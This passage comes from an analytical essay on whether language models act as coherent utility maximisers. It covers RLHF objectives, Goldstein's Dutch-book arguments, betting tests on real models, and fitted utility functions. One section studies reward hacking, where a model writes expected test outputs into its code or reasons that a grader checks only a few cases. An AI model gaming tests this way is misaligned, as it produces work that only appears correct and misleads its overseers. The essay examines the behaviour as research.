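The constant for each prompt also prevents comparisons between situations. Rawat illustrates this with an owner who has to keep or replace an engine, treating the engine's mileage as the prompt and the decision as the answer. Keeping the engine has a reward of 1.0 at low mileage and 0.2 at high mileage. Rawat calculates the optimal choice probabilities with β at 0.5, then infers the rewards from them. The inferred rewards for keeping the engine are 0.24 at low mileage and 0.30 at high mileage, so their order has reversed. The gap between keeping and replacing is still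 correct at each mileage, but the choices don't show which mileage the owner would rather have. A utility function over the world would also rank the two mileages, and an agent that had one might act to bring about the better situation. A chatbot trained on single answers doesn't choose its prompts, so this training gives it no reason to steer towards some prompts over others.

It is also unclear whose preferences the reward represents. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. Rawat recounts a proof by Ge and colleagues that if the reward has to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the standard way of fitting it can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

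If the raters split like the three equally common characters whose majority preferences formed a circle, no reward can match the pooled comparisons. The best-fitting reward gives all three answers the same score, so training on it leaves the reference model unchanged. Some newer methods drop the reward and train a model to win comparisons against other models. With these raters, the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average is to give each answer a third of the time. Rawat noted in March 2026 that nobody had yet run the economists' standard consistency tests on models trained this way.

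### Why the objective breaks independence

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, meaning that a coin toss between two options is worth the average of the two. The expected reward in J has this property, but the penalty does not. In the example, the penalty is 1.20 for always giving answer B and 1.61 for always giving answer C, yet a model that gives each half the time has a penalty of only 0.71. Including the rewards, the values of J are:

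- always B: 1 − 1.20 = −0.20
- always C: 2 − 1.61 = 0.39
- B or C with equal probability: 1.5 − 0.71 = 0.79

An agent that ranked its own output distributions by J would prefer C to B, but would prefer a coin toss between the two to C. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that replacing a half chance of C with a half chance of something worse makes the result worse. The parent with one concert ticket had the same pattern of preferences.

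Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of specifying a learning system's objective. They proved that objectives with a term like this penalty can rank behaviours in ways that no ordinary reward, added up step by step, can reproduce.

An agent with this objective could be exploitable. Suppose it can give up 0.1 of reward for a coin toss between B and C. It does so, and the coin lands on C. If it now considers only future outcomes, it values C for certain at 0.39 and another toss at 0.69 after subtracting the 0.1, so it tosses again, and it will keep giving up reward after every toss. If it evaluates its whole plan from the start, it counts the first toss as part of the plan and sees no benefit in a second. Like Thornley's agent, which remembers the options it has turned down, it must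 take the past into account to avoid the loss.

Pitis tries to reconcile objectives of this kind with expected utility by separating chance from choice. The four axioms apply only to lotteries that the environment runs, such as whether a server crashes. Separate conditions, including Luce's rule about irrelevant alternatives, govern the agent's own choices. Pitis proves that these conditions together imply softmax choice and a bonus for spreading choices out, and interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose rather than having an outcome imposed.

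The reconciliation depends on accepting the extra conditions, and Pitis concedes that one of them is strong. Under that condition, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if the action were unavailable. The theory also treats near-copies, like the two trips to Cardiff, as separate options. In Pitis's example, a model choosing among eleven equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of one another, gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91%. With the bonus weighted at 1, ten identical options worth 1 each are together worth 1 + log 10, or about 3.3, which is more than a single option worth 3. An agent with these values would give up some reward to have an option relisted under ten names. The KL penalty avoids this problem if the reference model divides an option's probability among its copies, because their total value then equals that of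 the original option.

J is part of the training procedure. A trained model could have probabilities close to the optimum without evaluating J or ranking its own output distributions in any other way.

### Does the model pursue reward?

The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* concerns a dispute between TurnTrout and Gwern. TurnTrout argued that a trained system will aim at reward only under conditions too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful systems. Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of training methods.

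The simpler training methods help explain TurnTrout's position. The software samples an answer from the model and scores it. The software then adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable if the score is above average, or less probable if it is below. The score sets the direction and size of the adjustment, but the network need not receive it as an input. If a model gets a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, training will strengthen whatever computation led to the passing code, such as looking for the line that caused the error, even if that computation involves no idea of reward.

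Training selects for high reward, but it need not eventually produce a model that seeks reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If the tests are good, passing the tests, writing correct code and pleasing the grader all earn the same score, so we can't tell from the scores which of these the model has learned to pursue. Evolution likewise selected people for having descendants, but most people don't try to have as many as they can.

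There are also good arguments for Gwern's side. Some game-playing programs search through possible moves for the one with the highest predicted reward, so they do aim at reward, or at least at their prediction of it. A training method that involves no planning can also produce a network that plans. And a language model learns about rewards, graders and AI training from text before its own reward training starts. If it writes "the grader will probably check only these three cases" in its reasoning and then scores well, training makes that kind of reasoning more probable. Such reasoning isn't conclusive evidence that the model wants reward, since it might instead be trying to do well at the task or imitating stories about AI systems.

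Cheating on a task doesn't settle the dispute either. A model that writes the expected test results into its program instead of solving the problem might want reward, or it might just have learned to make tests pass. A better experiment would make the model choose between completing the task without reward and getting the reward without completing the task. A model that reliably took the reward, across many kinds of task and without being told to, would be pursuing it in a meaningful sense.

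Neither "the model will want reward" nor "the model won't want reward" seems justified as a general claim about reinforcement learning. Coherence also depends on whether the model pursues anything consistently. It might have learned one habit for fixing code, another for answering medical questions and a third for calming angry users, with no common aim. Each habit would earn high reward in its own setting, and a utility function covering all of them might be little better than a list of the habits. By contrast, Buchanan and Foster used a much more direct way of training a model to follow a chosen utility function.

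### When the reward depends on the result of a long task

An agent with tools might take two hundred steps to repair a program and get a single reward at the end, which depends on something outside the text: whether the program works. If it does, the agent gets the same reward whether it edited one file or another or looked up the answer. This training favours whatever reaches the result, which is closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal.

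Because the reward depends only on the result, the simplest methods reinforce every step of a successful run, including the useless ones. But useless steps also appear in failed runs, where training makes them less likely. Over many runs these effects tend to cancel, while steps that help become more common.

The formula for the optimum also needs a correction, because the agent controls its own commands but not their results. Suppose an agent can apply a patch that always earns a reward of 1, or attempt a rewrite that earns 2 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reference model chooses each with probability 0.5, and β is 1. The corrected formula first averages each option's reward over its possible outcomes. Both options average 1, so at the optimum the agent chooses each half the time. If we instead multiplied the probability of each complete run by exp(reward), as before, the agent would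 choose the rewrite 61% of the time. That figure is too high because the calculation also raises the chance that the rewrite succeeds, which the agent can't change.

So the ideal agent evaluates the environment's lotteries by their expected reward, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires, and the penalty affects only how the agent randomises its own choices. Pitis draws this distinction between chance and choice, and it provides the best argument that reward training leads to expected utility maximisation. The argument still assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the utility is the reward for one kind of task.

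Training on results, unlike training on text prediction, can also penalise a model for falling for a money pump. Suppose an agent starts with ten dollars, has to buy a part for eight, and gets a reward only if it succeeds. If it makes three circular trades that each lose it a dollar, it has seven dollars left and can't buy the part, so training makes those trades less probable. The agent's losses affect how its weights change, which gives the coherence argument a real mechanism in this case.

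Training discourages only losses that reduce the reward. If the part costs five dollars, the agent can waste three and still succeed, so training on its score doesn't discourage it from trading in circles. Training on separate tasks also doesn't settle how to trade one aim against another. Suppose the developers reward speed in one set of programming tasks and readability in another. If a user then asks for code that is both fast and readable, those rewards don't determine how much speed a gain in readability is worth. The agent's answer may depend on which set of tasks the request resembles more, and rewording the request could change it. Developers could set the trade-off by scoring both qualities in the same task, but they would have to do this for every pair of aims that might conflict, or hope that the model generalises from the pairs they covered.

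## Is a next-word predictor bound to be exploitable?

Training on results can discourage some losing trades. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that no amount of training could rule them all out, because of how a language model turns probabilities into words. He argues that someone could always construct a Dutch book or a money pump against a next-word predictor, however capable it became. His examples work, and they reveal a weakness in asking a model related questions one at a time. His claim that training can never remove the problem is harder to establish, and the losses measured in real models seem to have a different cause.

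### What the argument assumes

Goldstein's argument uses only two features of a language model: the network gives probabilities to possible next words, and software uses those probabilities to pick a word. He treats everything else, including post-training, as irrelevant.

Goldstein then assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities are consistent with what sentences mean, which he calls semantic coherence. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% after "Is A true?", it must give "no" a probability of 40% after "Is A not true?". If it gives "yes" 80% for A and 80% for B, it can't give "yes" 100% for "A and B". Real models sometimes violate this. He mentions a model that was trained on a sentence saying Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, but couldn't then answer who the first woman to travel to space was. GPT-4 made this kind of mistake much less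 often than GPT-3, and he thinks an ideal model would never make it.

He also assumes that the model stays uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. When asked how likely something is, it gives some probability to answering "20%" and some to answering "30%".

Under these assumptions, a model can give inconsistent answers even to yes-or-no questions. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 40% for each. It must then give "yes" 80% for "A or B". With greedy selection, it answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", which can't all be right. Some philosophers accept this because they think a speaker may give the most likely answer to each question. Goldstein doesn't try to refute them, but turns to bets, where the same pattern loses money.

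### A sure loss of 40 dollars

Goldstein imagines a casino game. The model gets a budget of 1,000 dollars, and for each claim it must name the price at which it would be equally happy to buy or sell a bet that pays 100 dollars if the claim is true. A and B are again incompatible. The model divides its probability among three hypotheses about the right prices, which Goldstein calls P1, P2 and P3:

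| Hypothesis | Probability | Price of A | Price of B | Price of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Every row is consistent, since the price of "A or B" is the sum of the other two. But greedy selection takes its answers from different rows. The most likely answer for A is 30 dollars, with a probability of 0.4, and for B it is 40 dollars. For "A or B", P2 and P3 both have 30 dollars, so that answer has a probability of 0.6.

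So the model buys bets on A and B for 70 dollars in total and sells a bet on "A or B" for 30, which leaves it 40 dollars down. If A or B turns out true, it collects 100 dollars on one of the bets it bought and pays out 100 on the one it sold. If neither is true, no more money changes hands, so it loses 40 dollars either way.

A person who was unsure between P1, P2 and P3 would average them. The price of A would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 21 dollars. B would cost 25 and "A or B" would cost 46, which is 21 + 25. An average of consistent price lists is always consistent, but a list made up of the most popular entry in each column may be inconsistent.

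Sampling looks worse than greedy selection, as Goldstein says. If the model draws each price in a separate conversation, the three prices are consistent only about 17% of the time, so a trader who sees them before betting can usually find a sure profit. But over many draws the prices average 21, 25 and 46, which are consistent. If a trader must choose their bets before seeing the prices, no set of bets makes money on average in every outcome.

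Software could easily remove the Dutch book by reading off the network's probability for each price and quoting the mean instead of picking one price. The network and its probabilities would stay the same, so Goldstein's result is about a network combined with a particular rule for picking words.

### A cycle of preferences

For the money pump, the model chooses between two of three actions at a time, and its probabilities reflect a spread of possible rankings:

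| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the table's rows for A, B, C and C, A, B, whose probabilities add up to 0.6. B is above C with probability 0.6, and C is above A with probability 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives one of these sums as 0.8, but his table gives 0.6.) With greedy selection, the model always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If it starts with A, it will pay a small fee to trade A for C, another to trade C for B, and a third to get A back.

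These probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, which would require the model to pick A over C at least half the time, because it does so only 40% of the time. They satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 is 0.8, which is less than 1. So they fit a mixture of consistent rankings, which is how we built them, but not a single utility function plus noise. Averaging helps here too, because each action's average position is second. An agent that chose by average position would be indifferent between all three and would have no reason to pay for a swap.

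With sampling, the chance that the model accepts all three swaps the first time is 0.6³, or about 22%. But a trader who repeats each refused offer in a new conversation needs an average of about 1.7 offers per swap, or five for the full circle.

A patient trader could also exploit a model with one utility function plus noise. If the fee is too small to affect the model's choices, the trader needs about seven offers to lead the earlier model, with logits of 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, through a full cycle of trades. The money pump therefore works on sampled choices even without Goldstein's cycle, though the cycle makes it somewhat faster.

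Goldstein's claim that a sampling model fails transitivity whenever it gives probability to two rankings isn't quite right. If both rankings put C last and disagree only about A and B, asking about each pair once can never produce a cycle. But a trader can still profit by charging the model to swap A for B and later charging it to swap back.

### Does it have to happen?

Goldstein's tables show that these failures can happen, but not that the architecture guarantees them, as he claims. The model with logits of 1.0, 0.6 and 0 is a counterexample to the general claim about preferences. Adding Gumbel noise to its logits can reproduce its choices, so it behaves like a mixture of rankings. It gives some probability to all six rankings, and only 32% to the most likely, A, B, C. It is therefore uncertain in the way Goldstein requires, and its probabilities for different pairs are consistent with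 each other. Yet greedy selection picks A over B, B over C and A over C, with no cycle.

Cycles arise only when the rankings disagree in a particular way, so spreading probability widely across them isn't enough. If every way of dividing probability among the six rankings of three options were equally likely, greedy selection would produce a cycle about one time in sixteen. Cycles become more common as the number of options grows. Goldstein partly accepts that the kind of disagreement matters when he writes that much depends on whether a model's uncertainty is confined to rankings that largely agree.

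The same example bears on whether we could treat a language model as Boltzmann-rational, a question Goldstein leaves open in a footnote. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks option i with a probability proportional to exp(EU(i)/T), which is the softmax formula with expected utilities in place of logits. Boltzmann choice only requires the better option to get a higher logit. That option then has the higher probability in every pair, so greedy selection can't produce a cycle of choices. Boltzmann choice doesn't require a probability to equal an expected value, so it is compatible with Goldstein's correct argument elsewhere in the paper that probabilities can't serve as expected values, because the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the probabilities of A and B when they are incompatible, but its expected value lies somewhere between theirs.

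A network that predicts one word at a time could work like this, and Buchanan and Foster's specially trained copies of Llama 3.1 came close to doing so. Even a perfect Boltzmann chooser would accept some bad swaps when it samples its choices.

According to another of Goldstein's footnotes, the Dutch book also requires that no hypothesis have more than half the probability, and that the less likely hypotheses agree with one another about "A or B" while disagreeing about A and about B. If P3's prices were instead 25 for A, 15 for B and 40 for "A or B", the greedy answers would be 30, 40 and 70, which are consistent.

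Goldstein has a further construction for cases like this, in which the model is asked whether the right price for "A or B" is either 30 or 40. It will say yes, because P2 and P3 together have a probability of 0.6. This answer contradicts the 70 it just quoted, but the contradiction is between statements, and the three quoted prices would still not lose the model any money. If one hypothesis has more than half the probability, neither construction works, because the model always gives that hypothesis's answer.

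### Answers within one conversation

The casino in Goldstein's example asks about each bet in a new conversation. In a single conversation, the model's earlier prices of 30 for A and 40 for B would be in its context, so it could answer 70 for "A or B". Goldstein agrees that a model could in principle be coherent in this way.

The cycle of preferences would disappear too, because each answer rules out some of the rankings in his table, as it did for the chatbot ranking three cities. If the model chooses A over B, the only rankings left are A-B-C and C-A-B, and the first is twice as likely as the second, so the model picks B over C and then A over C.

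The result then depends on the order of the questions. If the first question is about A and C, the model picks C. Three equally likely rankings remain, and two of them put B above A, so the model picks B over A, and A finishes last. Someone who controls the order of the questions can decide whether A ends up as the model's favourite or its least favourite, but can't pump money out of it.

Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, in which an agent sticks to its earlier decisions even when its current preferences favour something else. A person with circular preferences can avoid the money pump by remembering that they chose A over B and B over C, and refusing to trade A for C. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that this strategy has problems once it is spelled out in detail. His objection concerns what it is rational to do, but whether a trader can exploit a model depends only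 on whether the model sticks to its earlier answers. It may do so just because consistent answers are a likely continuation of the text.

It is less clear what such a model prefers. Its first few answers may create a preference that lasts as long as the conversation, or it may have circular preferences throughout, which the earlier answers override. Its choices could be the same in either case. Goldstein and Levinstein consider treating each session as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. They also consider the opposite view, that the model has one stable goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always believe what it writes.

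If each conversation is a separate agent, circular choices across conversations needn't make any agent irrational, but whoever deploys them can still lose money. Suppose a company runs a hundred copies of a purchasing assistant that all spend from one account. Each copy is consistent within its own conversation, but one will sell an item for 8 dollars that another will buy for 10. A supplier can buy from the first and sell to the second, making a sure profit at the company's expense. Giving every copy a shared log of past prices might be enough to prevent this.

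### Could a model be coherent on the inside?

In the yes-or-no example, the model's answers contradict one another but its token probabilities don't, since 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8. One could treat those probabilities as its real degrees of belief. Goldstein attributes a proposal of this kind to Hofweber and colleagues, in which we measure how strongly a model believes A by asking it whether A is the case and comparing the probability of all the ways of saying yes with that of all the ways of saying no. Their paper, *Are language models rational?* (2024), also raises a doubt about whether the rules of rationality apply to language models at all. Models learn from text that is generally incoherent, so it isn't obvious why we should require them to be coherent.

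Goldstein replies with the functional-role objection, that token probabilities lead to words with no desire in between. He grants that a network could in principle contain beliefs and utilities that determine its token probabilities, but argues that even this would not help. He asks you to imagine being trapped inside a language model, able to control only its token probabilities. Your friends outside would see you accept losing bets in the casino, and you might have to spell out "help" with the first letters of your answers.

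But a person who controlled the token probabilities could simply put almost all the probability on 21 dollars for A, 25 for B and 46 for "A or B", and lose nothing. This fails only if something forces them to spread the probability out, so the argument again depends on the assumption that models stay uncertain.

Goldstein gives two reasons for that assumption. Developers often add a penalty for extreme predictions during training, and a predictor of varied text does best by giving varied predictions. The second reason is a good one for base models, since their training loss is lowest when their predictions match the frequencies in the training data. Suppose 80% of the training data's answers to questions like "Is A or B true?" are "yes". If the model raises the probability of "no" from 20% to 51%, so that greedy selection matches its other answers, its average log loss rises from 0.50 to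 0.71. If it raises that probability to 100%, its loss is infinite whenever the answer is "yes".

This is also his main objection to models that give up semantic coherence. He considers a model that treats A and B as primary questions and adjusts its probabilities for "A or B" to match its answers to those questions. This could make the model's outputs consistent, at least in simple cases, but the model would predict text less well. He leaves open whether the method could work for a whole language.

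Post-training leaves the output mechanism unchanged, which is why Goldstein sets it aside, but it can remove the uncertainty that his proof also requires. Reward training with a small KL penalty can put almost all the probability on one answer. A model that reasons in writing can also list the three hypotheses, work out the average and then state 21 dollars, which is easy to predict once the calculation is in the text.

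### Good prediction can itself cause a loss

Goldstein expects that training for accurate prediction will make token probabilities more semantically coherent. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proves a result that suggests otherwise.

Suppose that half the authors in the training data say a certain claim is true and the other half say it is false. The believers write formally 70% of the time, and the deniers write casually 70% of the time. A perfect predictor will use the style as a clue to the author, so it will give the claim a probability of 70% in a formal context and 30% in a casual one. If a bet pays 100 dollars when the claim is true, a trader can sell it to the predictor for 70 dollars in formal language and buy it back for 30 dollars in casual language. The trader keeps 40 dollars whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger network wouldn't help,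 since the predictor is already perfect.

Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor has made no mistake, because style is evidence about who is writing. Relying on style becomes a problem when people use the predictor as an assistant. A user's casual wording is not evidence that the claim they are asking about is false, but nothing in the training objective makes the network treat the user's style differently from an author's. The result concerns training on text prediction alone, and developers can add other training that compares a model's answers across wordings.

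Dragonevskiy also tested models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When every question had the same format, the models' probabilities were already close to coherent. When the questions came in different formats, or included both a claim and its negation, a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training the models against a simulated trader removed much of that profit. In the 7-billion-parameter model, though, the low incoherence came with near-total confidence in most answers, and answers given with that much confidence can easily be consistent but wrong.

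### Betting against real models

*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books, partly because they can give different probabilities to sentences that mean the same thing. Later experiments support the prediction. In the largest, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns.

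The researchers gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and divided the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date. Including all the variations, they made 365,100 requests.

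They then treated the stated probabilities as prices and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the combined range from −1 to 1. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a trader who buys a third of a unit of the bet on each smaller range and sells a third of a unit of the bet on the combined range is guaranteed a profit of 0.011.

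The measure is the profit per unit staked, where a bet that can pay 100 dollars counts as a stake of 100. Goldstein's casino makes 40 dollars on 300 dollars of bets, or 0.133. Andrews and Sarkar prove that this figure is also the smallest limit on individual price changes that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. In Goldstein's example, the limit is 13.3 dollars per bet, which is enough to lower A to 16.7 dollars and B to 26.7, and raise "A or B" to 43.3.

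The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from OpenAI, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002, or about 20 cents per 100 dollars of bets. For six of the 100 combinations of stock and date, though, the profit was at least a dollar per 100 dollars. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.199, which is worse than Goldstein's example. The other 13 models included versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-5.6, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. No model traded anything, so these figures measure inconsistency rather than actual losses.

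The more coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100.

Most of the follow-up tests used GPT-OSS-120B. Its forecasts became less coherent when the researchers added questions that linked two stocks. Those questions raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the basic test. Having more questions to bet on could by itself have raised the profit, so the researchers also compared sets of eight questions with stronger or weaker logical links. The forecasts were less coherent on the strongly linked sets.

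Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", also affected the incoherence, and some could make it about ten times worse. A user's remark that their gut feeling put the probability at around 70% had one of the largest effects.

### Is Goldstein's mechanism to blame?

Andrews and Sarkar ran the basic test on GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Under Goldstein's hypotheses, five draws of the price of A would agree only about 1.5% of the time. So for most questions, this model lacks the uncertainty his Dutch book requires. If its probabilities also respected meaning, it would usually give the same consistent set of answers, and its prices would be nearly coherent. They aren't, which is evidence that semantic coherence has failed and the model confidently gives inconsistent answers to related questions. Averaging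 the five runs reduced the guaranteed profit only slightly, as one would expect if randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence.

Older results on GPT-4 are consistent with this. For any events A and B, the probabilities of A and B should have the same sum as the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B". *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Zhu and Griffiths in which GPT-4's stated probabilities deviated from rules like this in a consistent direction. Sampling from a set of coherent hypotheses would make individual answers inconsistent, but at temperature 1 the deviations would average out to zero, as they do with Goldstein's prices. People's probability judgements deviate in similar ways to GPT-4's, and in both, repeated judgements vary most for events of middling probability.

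A model without semantic coherence isn't ideally rational either, as Goldstein could point out, but that failure comes from something training might improve rather than from the mechanism in his proof. One test by Andrews and Sarkar suggests that improvement is possible. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one request, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero, and what remained was about what rounding would cause. This fits Goldstein's view that a model can be coherent within a single context, although the test covered only one model and one simple set of questions.

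A model could also give coherent prices without a shared context if it followed a consistent procedure. Suppose it always counted how many of the 60 past returns fell in a range and gave that fraction as its answer. If 20 fell between −1 and 0 and 22 fell between 0 and 1, it would give 33.3%, 36.7% and, for the two ranges together, 70%. Its prices would be coherent, apart from rounding, even if it answered each question in a separate session. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the counts reduced its incoherence, but telling it to do the counting itself and then apply its judgement made the incoherence considerably worse, so knowing a consistent procedure was not enough to make it coherent.

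There is less evidence about money pumps. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), another paper by Andrews, reports that language models have been exploitable by money pumps as well as Dutch books. It cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who also propose repairs. But Song and colleagues, and Buchanan and Foster, found few cycles in their transitivity tests. Models may be more consistent when choosing between two simple options than when giving exact probabilities, or the preference tests may just have been easier.

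Developers can also repair forecasts without changing the network. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) presents ArbitrageForecaster, a program that adjusts a model's forecasts using the profit a trader could make from them. If a model gives an event 70% and its negation 40%, a repair of this kind using the logarithmic penalty changes them to about 65% and 35%. The program has to know which questions are related, and this quickly gets difficult. Checking whether a set of probabilities for logically related claims is fully coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the number of claims grows. Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to a point. In that sense Goldstein's title is probably true of language models, but it is equally true of people, because the limit comes from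 computing power rather than next-word prediction.

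## Do a model's answers fit a single utility function?

When questions share one format, a single utility function predicts many language models' choices fairly well. It does less well when researchers improve an option slightly, ask for a price instead of a choice, or let the model reason first. Much of the apparent disagreement among published results arises because research teams count different things as inconsistencies.

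### Ranking five hundred outcomes

The best-known evidence for a good fit comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 one-line outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 chat models, 18 open and five proprietary, two outcomes at a time and asked which implied state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times at temperature 1, swapped the two outcomes, asked again, and pooled the answers into one probability.

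Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. Their software fitted a utility function to the answers so far, looked for pairs with similar utilities and few previous comparisons, and asked about those next. The function was a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of random variation σ(x):

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

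Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The utility function has about a thousand adjustable numbers, far fewer than one per pair, so it predicts answers for pairs that nobody has asked about.

The researchers held back some comparisons and tested whether the fitted function predicted the model's choices. Its predictions were more accurate for larger models. They also drew random triples of outcomes and checked for circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular. If a model chose at random between each pair, 25% of triples would be circular, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

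A model can have a low rate of circles and still guess often. For example, a model could have a firm ranking of the 500 outcomes but choose at random whenever two of them are within 40 places of each other. It would guess on about 15% of all pairs, yet only about 0.9% of random triples would be circular, and its ranking would predict about 92% of its answers. A random triple might contain a kayak, an asteroid impact and a fall in global poverty, and few models would rank those in a circle. The result is good evidence for a stable coarse ranking, but it is weak evidence about close calls.

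Song and colleagues tested closer choices, between gambles that mostly differed by a few percentage points in the odds and a little in the prize, and also found few violations of transitivity. They reset the model before every question, so it could not stay consistent by reading its earlier answers. However, one of their five sets of gambles was easier than the others because, as the paper lists it, two of the gambles are worse than a third in both odds and prize.

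### Are the numbers more than a ranking?

Transitivity concerns only the order of the outcomes. To test expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of 100 dollars and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were another outcome, and compared it with the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their odds. The two should be equal if the model maximises expected utility. The difference was smaller in more capable models, including when the lottery's description left out the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning.

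A model could easily have failed this test. The spacing of Thurstone's utilities depends on how consistently the model picks one outcome over another, whereas the spacing of von Neumann and Morgenstern's depends on its choices between lotteries, and the two need not agree. But the test is weaker for a very decisive model. If a model always picks A over B and B over C, any widely spaced numbers in the right order fit its answers, so B could be almost anywhere between A and C. A long list of outcomes helps, because distant outcomes are then linked through intermediate ones that are close enough for the model's choices between neighbors to vary. The spacing then depends on the answers in which the model is least consistent.

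The researchers also wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. If a model values a starting situation as a means to a good ending, the situation's utility should follow from the chances of each ending. This relationship held more closely in larger models. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so a good fit was not guaranteed.

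In large models, a probe could predict an outcome's fitted utility from the network's internal activity while the network processed that outcome alone. So the network carries information about an outcome's place in the ranking before it processes the alternative. The probe's success does not show that the network uses that information to choose.

### When the answer depends on the order

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was 10,000 dollars, and the car in both orders when the amount was 1,000 dollars. They concluded that GPT-4o answers A when it is indifferent but must choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B in such cases. When the two orders are pooled, a model that always answers A has chosen each option 50% of the time, so the fitted function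 assigns the two options nearly equal utilities.

As further support, they report that the utility function predicts held-out comparisons much better after pooling. But a utility function over outcomes can't represent a bias towards the letter A, so removing that bias should improve the fit whatever caused the bias.

Pooling can also make a real preference look like indifference. Suppose the content of the options adds 1 to the logit for the money, and a bias towards A adds 3 to the logit for whichever option comes first. At temperature 1, the model picks the money 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second. The pooled figure is 55%, which still ranks the money first but is much closer to a tie than the 73% that the preference for money would produce on its own. Buchanan and Foster's method of averaging logits avoids this if the bias is the same in both orders.

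Thornley's small bonus would help distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, or from a weak preference that the bias towards A outweighs. GPT-4o's choices at $1,000 and $10,000 can't settle this because the amounts are too far apart.

A fitted utility function can also hide circular preferences by giving all the outcomes in a circle equal utilities, as the best-fitting reward did for the raters with circular majority preferences. Only the function's failed predictions then distinguish the circle from a tie, so the accuracy of its predictions is more informative than the utilities themselves.

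### What is the model choosing between?

Mazeika and colleagues also used their method to calculate exchange rates between lives. They asked GPT-4o about different numbers of people in different countries, and for each country fitted a curve of the form

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. They then worked out how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o appeared to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

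Critics objected that the prompt asks which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, not whom it would save. Suppose one piece of news is that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria, and the other is that someone in the United States has. Malaria is common in Nigeria but rare in the United States, so the American case may be a sign of an outbreak. Someone could prefer the news from Nigeria for that reason, without thinking that American lives are worth less.

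The researchers replied that they had meant the models to compare states of the world, relative to some normal baseline. They had added the phrase "who would otherwise die" to check that differences in healthcare were not driving the answers, and they said this barely changed the size of the utilities. They agreed that they should have been clearer about whether choosing one outcome ruled out the other. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that the answers are consistent, but not of the claim about the value of lives, since a utility for a piece of news includes everything the news implies. Ngo's question about what counts as an outcome comes up again, even though the researchers wrote the list of outcomes themselves.

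The logarithm in the curve also makes the exchange rates look dramatic. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. With a difference of 1.15, the rate is about 3 to 1 when a is 1 and 10 to 1 when a is 0.5. A model whose answers depend little on the number of lives will therefore seem to value lives in different countries very unequally.

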